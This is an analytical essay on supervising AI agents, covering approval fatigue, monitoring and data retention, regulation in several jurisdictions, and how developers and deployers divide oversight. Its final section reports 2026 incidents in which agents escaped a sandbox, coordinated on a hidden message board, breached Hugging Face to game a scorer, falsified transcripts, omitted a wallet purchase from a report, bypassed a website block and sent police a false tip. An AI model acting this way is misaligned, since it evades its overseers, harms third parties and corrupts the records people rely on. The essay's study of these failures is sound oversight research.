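People tend to stop checking an agent's permission requests carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests, compared with the 93% the company reported earlier. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

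A controlled experiment in the same article is better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent on coding tasks. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's performance stayed the same.

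The gap may be somewhat overstated, because Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default and the testers had none of their own work at stake. An engineer protecting her company's database might read more carefully. Low stakes less easily explain the decline over a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

Frequent permission requests also lead people to switch the checks off. In June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules that let some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks fully bypassed.

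People seem to pay more attention when the agent asks them about something larger. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections probably reflect taste rather than safety concerns, but they show that people don't approve everything by habit.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own checking, can lead reviewers to trust a monitor too much. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people may accept an AI system's recommendation when checking it would take more effort than relying on it. Reviewers can also trust a monitor too little. When automated monitors flagged flawed training environments at Anthropic, human reviewers dismissed some flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use for longer than they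 should have. If most flags are false, dismissing one is usually correct, so a reviewer who has dismissed hundreds has little reason to study the next one closely.

In 2022, the technology policy scholar Ben Green argued that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise systems that people cannot oversee. Such a rule reassures the public and lets the organisation blame a reviewer who had no realistic chance of catching the errors. The experiment with the 1,053 testers gives this argument some support. Those sessions would have complied with a regulation requiring a person to approve every command, but most of the dangerous commands would still have gone through.

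People should remain part of the process. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its engineers concede that auto mode may be a step backwards for somebody who checks every action carefully. Shi and DiFranzo argue that the placement of checkpoints is the important question, and they would concentrate human attention on actions that are hard to reverse, highly uncertain or likely to affect people other than the user. A checkpoint for a payment, for example, needs to appear before the money is sent.

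Outsiders trying to judge whether anyone can stop an agent in time will usually find more public documentation about its logs than about where its checkpoints are. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and governance texts about agents. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring records, but only 6 clearly described where checkpoints were placed, and only 1 clearly described a way for affected people to challenge an action. They chose sources rich in technical detail, and organisations may have controls they don't describe publicly.

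This suggests that the hospital should ask the clerk about only a few invoices and measure how well she does. It could occasionally place a fake doubtful invoice in her queue, much as Anthropic did with its testers, and count how often she stops it. If she rarely did, the finance director would learn that the hospital's human oversight was mostly nominal.

### Who holds the records

A good log also contains confidential information. The invoice agent's log would include suppliers' bank details, staff e-mails and perhaps patients' names from bills for treatment. Recording more increases the damage a leak would do and gives more people a reason to object to someone else holding the records.

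Monitoring conflicts most with customer privacy when the developer does the monitoring. Many banks, hospitals and law firms want "zero data retention", a contract under which the developer does not keep the customer's requests or the model's answers after processing them. The developer can still check each exchange as it happens, but cannot compare it with earlier exchanges or with those on other accounts.

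Anthropic decided in 2026 that this was too little for its most capable models. It says that since 9 June it has required 30 days of data retention for them, including from most customers with zero-retention contracts. Employees cannot read the data by default. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

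For customers that cannot accept this, both Anthropic and OpenAI have designed arrangements in which software checks the records but the developer's staff never read them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed in August. The records stay on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted so that only the customer's keys can unlock them. An automated system looks for patterns across related exchanges. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer receives the full details and can share them in an appeal.

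Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer can keep the records in its own cloud account, under its own keys. Anthropic operates the software that analyses a rolling window of activity and sends any flags directly to the customer, whose own staff review them. Anthropic plans to make the system broadly available later in the autumn of 2026. Until then, it is offering eligible customers zero retention on two of its newest models, which rules out checks that depend on stored history.

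These schemes change who supervises as well as who stores the data. If every flag goes to the hospital, the hospital needs somebody who can understand it and act on it, day or night. Many hospitals have a security team for this, but a small clinic may not, and its flags could sit unread. Alerts that only the customer sees also offer no protection if the customer is misusing the agent. OpenAI retains the category and severity, which let it decide whether to act against an account, though it may have to decide without knowing what happened.

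Customers have to trust software that they can't easily inspect. Any program that classifies a record has to process its contents somewhere, and the customer needs assurance that only the classification leaves that place. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges of such designs in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Updates are difficult because a system that protects privacy today might not do so after the developer changes it.

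The contracts also contain exceptions. Under its terms, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer after giving written notice. Its staff may then read content that its classifiers have flagged, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. This power seems sensible in an emergency, but a hospital that has promised patients that no outsider will read their records should know about it before signing.

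### What monitoring costs and whether the capacity exists

Monitoring costs money for storage, computing and people. Anthropic does not charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but customers who keep the records themselves pay their cloud provider to store, read and transfer them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic says auto mode's classifier uses a small number of extra tokens (the units of text a model processes) for each action it checks. In August 2026, the company stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for these tokens.

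Monitoring can add little computation largely because checks can run in stages. If a light check adds a share *c* to the computation needed to run a model, a thorough check would add *C* if it ran on all traffic, and the light check flags a share *s* of traffic for the thorough one, the total added is *c* + *sC*. For illustration, if the light check adds 0.5% and flags 2% of traffic, and the thorough check would add 23% if it ran on everything, the total is about 1%. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report a similar saving in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*. They write that Anthropic cut the overhead of the classifiers that screen its models' outputs from 23% to about 1% by reserving the more intensive analysis for traffic that a lightweight check had flagged.

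Madhulika Srikumar of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations argue that regulators and safety experts are relying on monitoring capacity that most organisations do not have. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls for monitoring an agent's reasoning for unsafe plans before it acts. Srikumar and Nguyen also say that the share of agents' tools that take actions, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

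Srikumar and Nguyen use the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients to show the gaps in monitoring. Recording every step of every agent would be impractically expensive, and several companies hold the records and do not share them. Checking the agents in real time adds computing and engineering costs. When a monitor flags a possible violation, someone who knows banking has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement or discriminated against a client. Security teams already struggle with this kind of work, receiving thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a figure that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout.

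In the short term, they recommend matching monitoring to risk. An agent that summarises meetings needs much less monitoring than one that checks loan applications, but they think organisations currently decide what to monitor based on their engineering budgets. They also recommend recording the important events instead of every step. In the longer term, they want a shared log format that records which model an agent used, which tools it called and which data it opened, with rules on access and retention built in from the start. The bank could then combine records from different suppliers and run one monitor over all of them.

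One of their models for this is network security, where companies handle huge volumes of traffic by recording perhaps one packet in 1,000. Such sampling is useful for spotting broad trends but would be nearly useless for catching rare, costly errors. If the hospital reviewed one invoice in 1,000 and one in 10,000 was bad, it would expect to find a bad one about once every 90 years. Every payment therefore needs a check, and sampling is better kept for work where a single mistake does little harm.

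Confinement cannot replace monitoring for permitted actions such as sending e-mail, because the hospital cannot write a rule in advance for every possible mistake. Srikumar and Nguyen go further in replying to people who would have organisations put their effort into confinement instead. They argue that limits work only against failures somebody has predicted, and that monitoring is for the rest. This is a little too simple, since disconnecting a machine from the network also blocks uses of the network that nobody foresaw.

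Anthropic was able to scan 481 million transcripts, but The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that almost no other developer could run such a search. It adds that companies have to report incidents only once they know about them, so the cost of finding them becomes a public policy problem. A hospital would find it even harder to build such a system. It will probably buy its monitoring from the developer or a software vendor, and will then depend on the seller's assumptions about which actions are dangerous.

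## How supervision is divided between developer and deployer

Even if the hospital buys its monitoring from the developer, somebody still has to act on the alerts. Existing rules mostly have the developer make supervision possible and the deployer carry it out day to day. The rules differ in how much of this division they set by law and how much they leave to contracts.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

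Three articles of the AI Act cover supervision of the systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 covers design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state. The provider of an agent that makes payments would have to work out what a safe state is, since it isn't safe to stop the agent after it sends a payment but before it records the payment.

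The Act's preamble links this duty to confinement. According to the *Recital 73* page in law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act, the measures should, where appropriate, include built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A clerk who receives alerts but cannot suspend the agent would not meet that standard. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the public authority.

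Two details weaken these duties. The deployer monitors "on the basis of the instructions for use", so it may look only for problems the provider anticipated. It also has to keep only the logs under its control, which may exclude those of an agent that runs on someone else's servers.

According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the provider must continue to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after the sale, throughout the system's lifetime. Where relevant, this includes data on how the system interacts with other AI systems. The data can come from deployers or other sources. The provider therefore monitors how the system performs across its customers, while each deployer monitors its own use.

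This arrangement depends on deployers carrying out their duties, and many may not know they have any. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner who helps deployers prepare for the Act describes a common belief that these duties are "the vendor's job". This is one adviser's experience with clients, so it doesn't show how widespread the belief is.

An agent's provider may also be a different company from the one that trained its model. The AI Act, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. If a software vendor builds an agent on another company's model and sells it under its own brand, the vendor is the provider. It would then have to monitor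 an agent whose underlying model it cannot retrain.

### Which agents the Act covers, and from when

High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first covers systems used in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The second covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws. An agent that pays a hospital's suppliers probably belongs to neither group, but one that screens the hospital's job applicants probably belongs to the first. The hospital could therefore have detailed legal duties for its recruitment agent that don't apply to its payment agent.

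Other laws still apply to the invoice agent. In *Chilling autonomy*, Cihon argues that existing laws on liability, consumer protection and cyber crime can steer developers towards agents that people can oversee. But such laws usually take effect after something has gone wrong, and they don't specify whom the hospital should put in charge beforehand.

The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. If a state-run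 hospital counts as a public authority, it could buy a recruitment agent in 2027, leave the design unchanged, and have no duties under Article 26 until 2030.

In the wording on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* page, the delay covers only parts of the Act's third chapter. Article 72 is in the ninth, so it has formally applied since August 2026. It probably has little practical effect yet, because it requires providers to check compliance with requirements that do not apply until December 2027, and the Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on how to plan the monitoring.

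### Singapore, the United States and China

Singapore's framework for agentic AI is guidance for organisations that deploy agents. Its accountability section covers responsibilities inside and outside the organisation. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) reports that these should extend to developers, deployers, operators and end users. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, another law firm's summary, adds that the framework advises tying an agent to a human user or department that authorises its actions. The organisation should also agree with outside parties, such as the model's developer, on who bears which risks and obligations.

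Under this approach, the hospital would name its finance department as supervisor and write the developer's duties into a contract. The approach is flexible and, unlike the AI Act's high-risk rules, would cover the invoice agent. Its weakness is that the terms depend on the deployer's bargaining power. A national health service might persuade a large AI company to promise early warning of faults, but a small clinic will usually have to accept the standard terms.

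The United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a more general framework for managing AI risk. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, describes it as a voluntary resource for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. The framework has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and its supplement on generative AI lets each organisation apply them according to its own needs, resources and tolerance for risk. Wang interprets this as strong support for supervision by the deployer. That seems to overstate the case, because a developer can use the same functions. A hospital and a developer could both follow the framework carefully and each conclude that the other was checking for false invoices.

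In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Earlier Chinese regulation had focused on generative AI, with rules on registering models, moderating content and handling data. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes the guidelines as the first to treat agents as a separate subject. They set priorities for 19 areas of use, including healthcare, banking and the courts. The University of Hong Kong's note *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) calls this approach top-down and contrasts it with Singapore's bottom-up one. Chinese state agencies indicate where agents should spread first, while in Singapore each organisation assesses its own uses of agents. China's list of priority areas does not settle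 who should supervise an agent in a particular hospital.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a more useful principle, which is to divide responsibility according to each party's actual control over models, permissions and applications, its access to information, and its ability to respond. Its writing group is mostly Chinese and does not speak for any government. To apply the principle, an organisation has to work out, for each possible failure, who could have seen it and who could have stopped it.

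### Separate duties for self-driving cars

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility for self-driving vehicles among separate bodies. Each vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", such as its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. A person in the car who could take over is generally not liable for the driving while the system is in control. If nobody aboard has that role, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and respond to problems such as a breakdown.

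At the hospital, the same division would make the developer responsible for how well the agent reads and matches invoices, and the finance department responsible for overseeing its daily work. An investigator would then know from the start which of them to approach about a given failure.

Cars are an easier case than agents, however. Traffic rules are public and apply to every vehicle, so a manufacturer can build a car that drives correctly without knowing why the passenger is travelling. Whether an agent should pay an invoice depends on facts about the hospital using it, including what it ordered and what arrived. A law on agents could therefore assign the developer less responsibility for an agent's behaviour than the UK Act assigns the self-driving entity for a car's.

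### The case for the developer

The developer usually learns about a model's failures first. It tests the model for months before any customer sees it, has the training records, and can run experiments that customers can't. Wang, who mostly argues for the deployer, concedes that the developer may be the only party able to detect some dangerous capabilities before release.

The developer can also see many customers at once, which matters most for rare faults. If a fault affects a share *p* of invoices and each of *k* customers handles *n* invoices a day, the average wait for the first case is 1/(*pnk*) days. With one faulty payment per million invoices and 300 invoices a day, a single hospital would wait about nine years for its first case, which would look like an accident. A developer that could see 1,000 such hospitals would wait just over three days, and after a month it would have about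 nine cases to compare.

If the developer finds a serious fault, it can withdraw or repair the model for everyone. If hospitals supervised their agents separately, each would need its own warning, and some warnings would arrive outside working hours. Central supervision also protects customers who are bad at supervising, since a clinic with no security staff gets the same safeguards as a university hospital. A customer who wants to misuse the agent cannot switch those safeguards off.

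This case is strongest for models that run on the developer's own servers. If the hospital runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer cannot watch the agent or stop it. Even with a hosted model, the hospital's contract may prevent the developer from keeping the records it would need to compare customers. If only a few customers have a problem, the developer might also reasonably hesitate to stop every copy, because that would halt payments at a thousand hospitals.

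### The case for the deployer

The deployer knows what an agent's action means in context. Wang gives the example of an agent sending a file to an outside law firm. The developer sees a file transfer, but the deployer knows whether the firm is an approved partner, whether the account belongs to the company, and whether anyone cleared the document for release. The same applies to a change to a live computer system, which may be routine one day and disastrous another.

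The deployer also gives the agent its authority and can revoke it without anyone's permission. The hospital can freeze the agent's payment account within minutes and have staff pay urgent bills by hand, without affecting other hospitals' suppliers. If the hospital uses agents from three developers, only the hospital can see how those agents affect each other.

The hospital will also have to explain a wrong payment to its auditors. Wang cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of chief information and technology officers were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Giving developers the final decision would widen the gap between accountability and control. It would also let a handful of companies decide what thousands of hospitals, banks and public offices may do. At the same time, developers disclose less about their models than they used to, according to one index Wang cites.

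A deployer can organise this supervision in stages. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes that an agent first only advise, then share work with people, then do limited tasks under review, and finally act more freely within set rules. The deployer would set thresholds above which a person must approve an action, and relax them only after the agent has proved reliable. The design is plausible but untested. In the paper's example, an e-mail agent sends its approval request to the person who started the task. That would be a poor choice for payments, because a clerk who was fooled into forwarding a false invoice would also be the one approving the payment.

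The main difficulty for deployers is having the capacity to supervise their agents, which small clinics often lack. A deployer also doesn't bear all the consequences of what its agent does. If a hospital's invoice agent emails one supplier the bank details of all the others, much of the loss may fall on the suppliers, who had no say in how the hospital supervised the agent.

### Wang's comparison

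Wang compares the two positions on six criteria.

| Criterion | Meaning | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence alignment | The party in charge bears the consequences | Weak to moderate | Strong |
| Context sensitivity | It can tell apart actions that look alike but differ in importance | Moderate | Strong |
| Runtime portability | Its control works across software from different suppliers | Weak | Strong |
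| Evidentiary closure | It leaves a record of the action, the rule and the review | Moderate | Strong |
| Frontier-risk visibility | It can see dangerous capabilities early | Strong | Moderate |
| Anti-concentration | It avoids giving a few companies more power | Weak | Strong |

The deployer rates better on five of the six, but the count means little because the ratings are one author's judgements, based on policy documents, company statements and surveys. Wang works for the Toronto company Ond Holdings, and the paper promotes a scheme called Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, in which each action carries a record of the rules, the approval and the outcome. Wang acknowledges that closeness to the scheme creates a risk of bias.

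The choice of criteria also affects the result. No criterion covers finding a fault that many customers share or stopping every copy of a model, and the developer would score higher on both. "Evidentiary closure" favours the deployer partly because Wang assumes a deployer that already keeps good records. The deployer's "moderate" rating for seeing dangerous capabilities is also generous, given the advantage Wang concedes to the developer.

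The comparison is more useful as a list of reasons, and Wang's conclusion is less one-sided than the table. Wang would still have the developer decide whether to release a model or give it dangerous tools, and the deployer decide whether a particular action may go ahead. Both must agree to any action that raises both kinds of risk.

### Two failures at the hospital

Suppose a fraudster tricks hospital staff into registering a fake company as a supplier and placing an order for a service that nobody will deliver. The company then sends an invoice for $1,900. The invoice agent finds a listed supplier, a matching order and an amount below the limit, so it pays.

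The model worked correctly, so the developer had no fault to find. Even a complete transcript would look like those of thousands of legitimate payments. The hospital could have discovered the fraud by asking the department whether it had received the service, or by looking the supplier up in a public register. It could then have held the payment, removed the supplier and called its bank. The developer could have helped only if the same supplier had invoiced many hospitals and their contracts had allowed the developer to compare the invoices.

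Now suppose a new version of the model mistakes some credit notes for invoices. A credit note records money the supplier owes the hospital, so the agent pays when it should be collecting. Every copy of the model makes this mistake with one document in 10,000.

At 300 documents a day, the error would occur at the hospital about once a month. A clerk comparing the ledger with a supplier's statement might notice it, recover the money and treat it as a one-off. She could make the agent pass every credit note to staff, but that would solve the problem only at her hospital. Across 1,000 hospitals, the error would occur about 30 times a day. If hospitals reported one case in ten, the developer would receive about three reports a day, enough for it to reproduce the error in a test and return every customer to the previous version.

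| Failure | Who could see it | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to a false supplier | The hospital; the developer only by comparing customers | The hospital |
| Credit notes paid in error | The hospital, one case at a time; the developer, once several hospitals report | The hospital for itself; the developer for everyone |

Neither party could have handled both failures well alone. With the credit notes, the developer could repair every copy of the model, but it depended on somebody at a hospital to recognise the document, because the mistaken payment looked valid in its records. The AI Act's duty to inform the provider would help here, but it probably doesn't cover an invoice agent. The hospital would therefore need a contract that gives it a place to report errors, notice of model changes, and the option of returning to an earlier version.

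### Where the layered answer leaves gaps

Most of the evidence favours dividing the work roughly as Wang suggests, with the developer limiting what the model can do and the deployer authorising particular actions. But the credit-note error falls under neither task, because the model has no dangerous capability that would have justified withholding it, and each wrong payment passed the hospital's checks. Somebody also has to check whether a released model still does its ordinary work properly. Article 72 assigns that duty for high-risk systems. For other agents, the duty depends on the contract, which often doesn't assign it to anyone.

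This division also depends on the developer and deployer being separate organisations. In internal deployment, the developer both sets the model's limits and authorises its actions. This looks ideal on several of Wang's criteria, since one company knows the model, understands the work and controls the accounts. Wang accepts that developer control may be enough within a single company's systems, provided the actions are low-risk and affect only those systems. That condition excludes the most worrying cases, such as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which was neither the developer nor the deployer.

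When the developer and deployer are separate organisations, each has its own records and its own reasons to object to the other's mistakes. A hospital that loses money will complain to the developer, but a developer that deploys an agent internally has no such customer.

The EU AI Act covers only some of the agents that developers use themselves. Its definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU, so one company can be both provider and deployer. But the Act excludes systems made and used solely for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Act probably would not cover an unreleased agent that helps a developer's researchers train the next model. It could cover an agent in routine use in the developer's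 finance office, but the high-risk duties would apply only if the agent's task was on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

One way to preserve the division would be to follow the UK's law on self-driving vehicles, which allows a single company to be both the authorised entity and the licensed operator but requires a separate approval for each role. Under a similar rule for agents, a developer would have to convince an outside body that its model was safe enough to use and, separately, that somebody competent was watching the agents inside the company and could stop them.

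## What happened in 2026 when developers supervised their own agents

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each tested powerful agents that they were also responsible for supervising, and agents from both companies reached other people's systems. An escape alone is weak evidence of poor supervision, because even a careful supervisor may face an agent that finds an unknown flaw. Better evidence is how long the developer took to notice, who noticed first, and when the people affected heard about it.

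### How long detection took

| Who was affected | When it happened | When the developer found it | First known to notice | When those affected heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face | 20 July |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI's agent) | 18 June | August | OpenAI | 10 September |
| Outside systems in a security test (Anthropic's agent) | January | August | Anthropic | By September |
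| Outside systems in three further security tests (Anthropic's agents) | From April | From 23 July | Anthropic | By September |
| Philadelphia police (Anthropic's agent) | 18 July | 28 September | Anthropic | 8 October |

How long a victim waits to hear about an incident depends on how quickly the developer notices it, which is mostly a matter of monitoring, and how quickly the people who know then tell anyone. With the Philadelphia tip, Anthropic took 72 days to notice and another ten to tell the police. The Australian government waited 84 days, and OpenAI knew about the incident for at least ten of them. Some delay after noticing is reasonable, since a company has to work out what happened and whom to call, but a victim can't change a password or check its records until it knows.

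An agent that paid the wrong accounts every working day for ten weeks could lose the hospital a ruinous $5 million, even with its daily cap of $100,000.

Other cases had similar delays. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian article relaying reporting by Fortune, reported that OpenAI's public log contained 19 incidents in October. Most happened in May or June, but OpenAI identified or published them months later. OpenAI had just added four cases from June, three of which it had discovered only in August or September.

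Two of those four show why a supervisor can't rely on an agent's results or on the agent's account of its work. In one, an agent used a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to buy something it needed for a coding task. The wallet held only test currency, but the agent left the purchase out of its report, according to Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*. In the other, an agent got around a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The AI model grading the task marked some answers right and others wrong, but did not consistently flag how the agent had obtained the data.

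### Three warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of hacking skills. The test machines had no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software from an internal server that did. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found ways to use that server to reach the internet and to leave each other messages.

People at OpenAI saw parts of this well before July. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board, along with some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responding staff traced it to a hacking test and saw agents using the server as a message board and a route into the network. OpenAI's technical report says the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator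 access to the server the day before.

The server failed on 4 July after days of heavy use by the agents. Responders then found the administrator-level break-in, took the server offline and removed the stolen access. Rebuilding the server also happened to erase the messages. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents had a new message board the next day, and three days later they had broken into Hugging Face.

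Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure to notice some warning signs and to act on others. The failure to act seems more serious, and a better detector would not have prevented it. By the end of June, OpenAI's staff had seen both the forbidden internet access and the message board, but the information did not reach the people who could have halted the tests.

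Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself, KQED reports. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI began investigating its own agents on 19 July, after an alert about activity on its internal systems that was separate from the events at Hugging Face. On 20 July, its investigators found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's own investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server, so it might have made the connection without OpenAI's help. OpenAI was responsible for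 supervising the agents, but it learned of their attack on Hugging Face a week after the attack had ended.

### The monitors that did not run

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning. They covered many of its most advanced training runs and a large majority of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in which the agents attacked Hugging Face. The company estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

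This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic because OpenAI's researchers improved their monitoring using the kinds of behaviour they had already found in the investigation. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June, the alert arrived and the staff understood much of what had caused it, but the run continued.

OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it uses in its public products, to measure what the models could do without them. After the incident, it tested some of those safeguards and found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to attack the infrastructure during this test by a factor of more than 100. Customers therefore probably face a much lower risk than the July incident might suggest. But without those safeguards, containing the models depended more on the sandbox, which had a flaw, and the monitors, which were not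 running.

The tasks made matters worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some may have had no solution. These 198 tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the incident. If a supervisor had removed the impossible tasks beforehand, the agents would have had much less reason to look for another way.

### What outside investigators found

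OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the agents' behaviour: two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

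The agents were trying to learn how the program that scored their tests worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. Many had already obtained the answers by cheating, but wrongly expected the scorer to also check how they had got them. OpenAI says the attack did not improve their scores.

Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was under way, more than 90% quickly joined it. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they expected the group's work to be useful and were inclined to help other agents. OpenAI also published examples of agents that refused, and of some that tried to stop the transfer of private data. A few refusals did not stop the attack, because hundreds of other agents could continue it.

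Coordination on this scale is hard to recognize for a supervisor who reviews one agent at a time. Some agents took on assignments from others and gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the group. A supervisor would have to read several transcripts together to understand why.

The investigators also found that at least 20% of the agents they studied expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and that in about 7% of the transcripts an agent had made it look as though it had run a different command. The alterations were small, and in the cases the investigators saw, the agents meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people, but a human reviewer would still have read a false record. The agents showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, which is an argument for letting at least one monitor read it.

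Wijk and colleagues focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not include OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Their work is good evidence of how the agents behaved, but the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. Publishing facts that embarrassed it counts in the company's favour, but no outsider has confirmed that the list of warnings is complete.

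### Anthropic's tests and the Philadelphia tip

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. In the incidents it found, a misconfigured test environment from an outside partner gave agents internet access without their having to break out. There was little else to stop them, so this one mistake exposed real companies. The Next Web reports that the same partner built the environment for all four cases, including one from January that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

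Google and Meta also had incidents involving an outside testing firm. The Next Web reports that Meta's model hacked a real company during a safety test, and describes the summer's incidents as "three breaches, three labs, one vendor". A specialist firm may be better than the developer at building such tests, but its mistakes can affect several developers at once, and somebody has to check its work.

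Anthropic reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, which also made incidents easy to miss. If a reviewer samples a share *s* of runs at random and *k* of them contain an incident, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. A 5% sample would have had about a 19% chance of including at least one of those runs, and a 5% chance of catching an incident that happened only once. Reviewing transcripts also finds incidents only after they have happened, too late to prevent them.

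In the spring, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and it was already monitoring its internal coding agents. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by outside partners. Both Anthropic and OpenAI monitored their everyday coding agents more closely than tests in which they had deliberately removed a model's safeguards, perhaps because they trusted the sandbox to make those tests safe.

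The Philadelphia tip had a different cause. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, including one about an unsolved homicide. The agent filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the agent was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone.

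Anthropic had given the agent access to live websites, so no sandbox failed. The access was too broad for the task, and nobody had anticipated that the agent would send a tip to the police. According to Search Engine Journal, the police system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the department's Real-Time Crime Center. The department still called the two-month delay "unacceptable". In another test, an unreleased Anthropic model submitted a real government form after losing its practice copy. A payment agent could make the same kind of mistake if a test version of the hospital's bank page failed to load and the live one opened instead.

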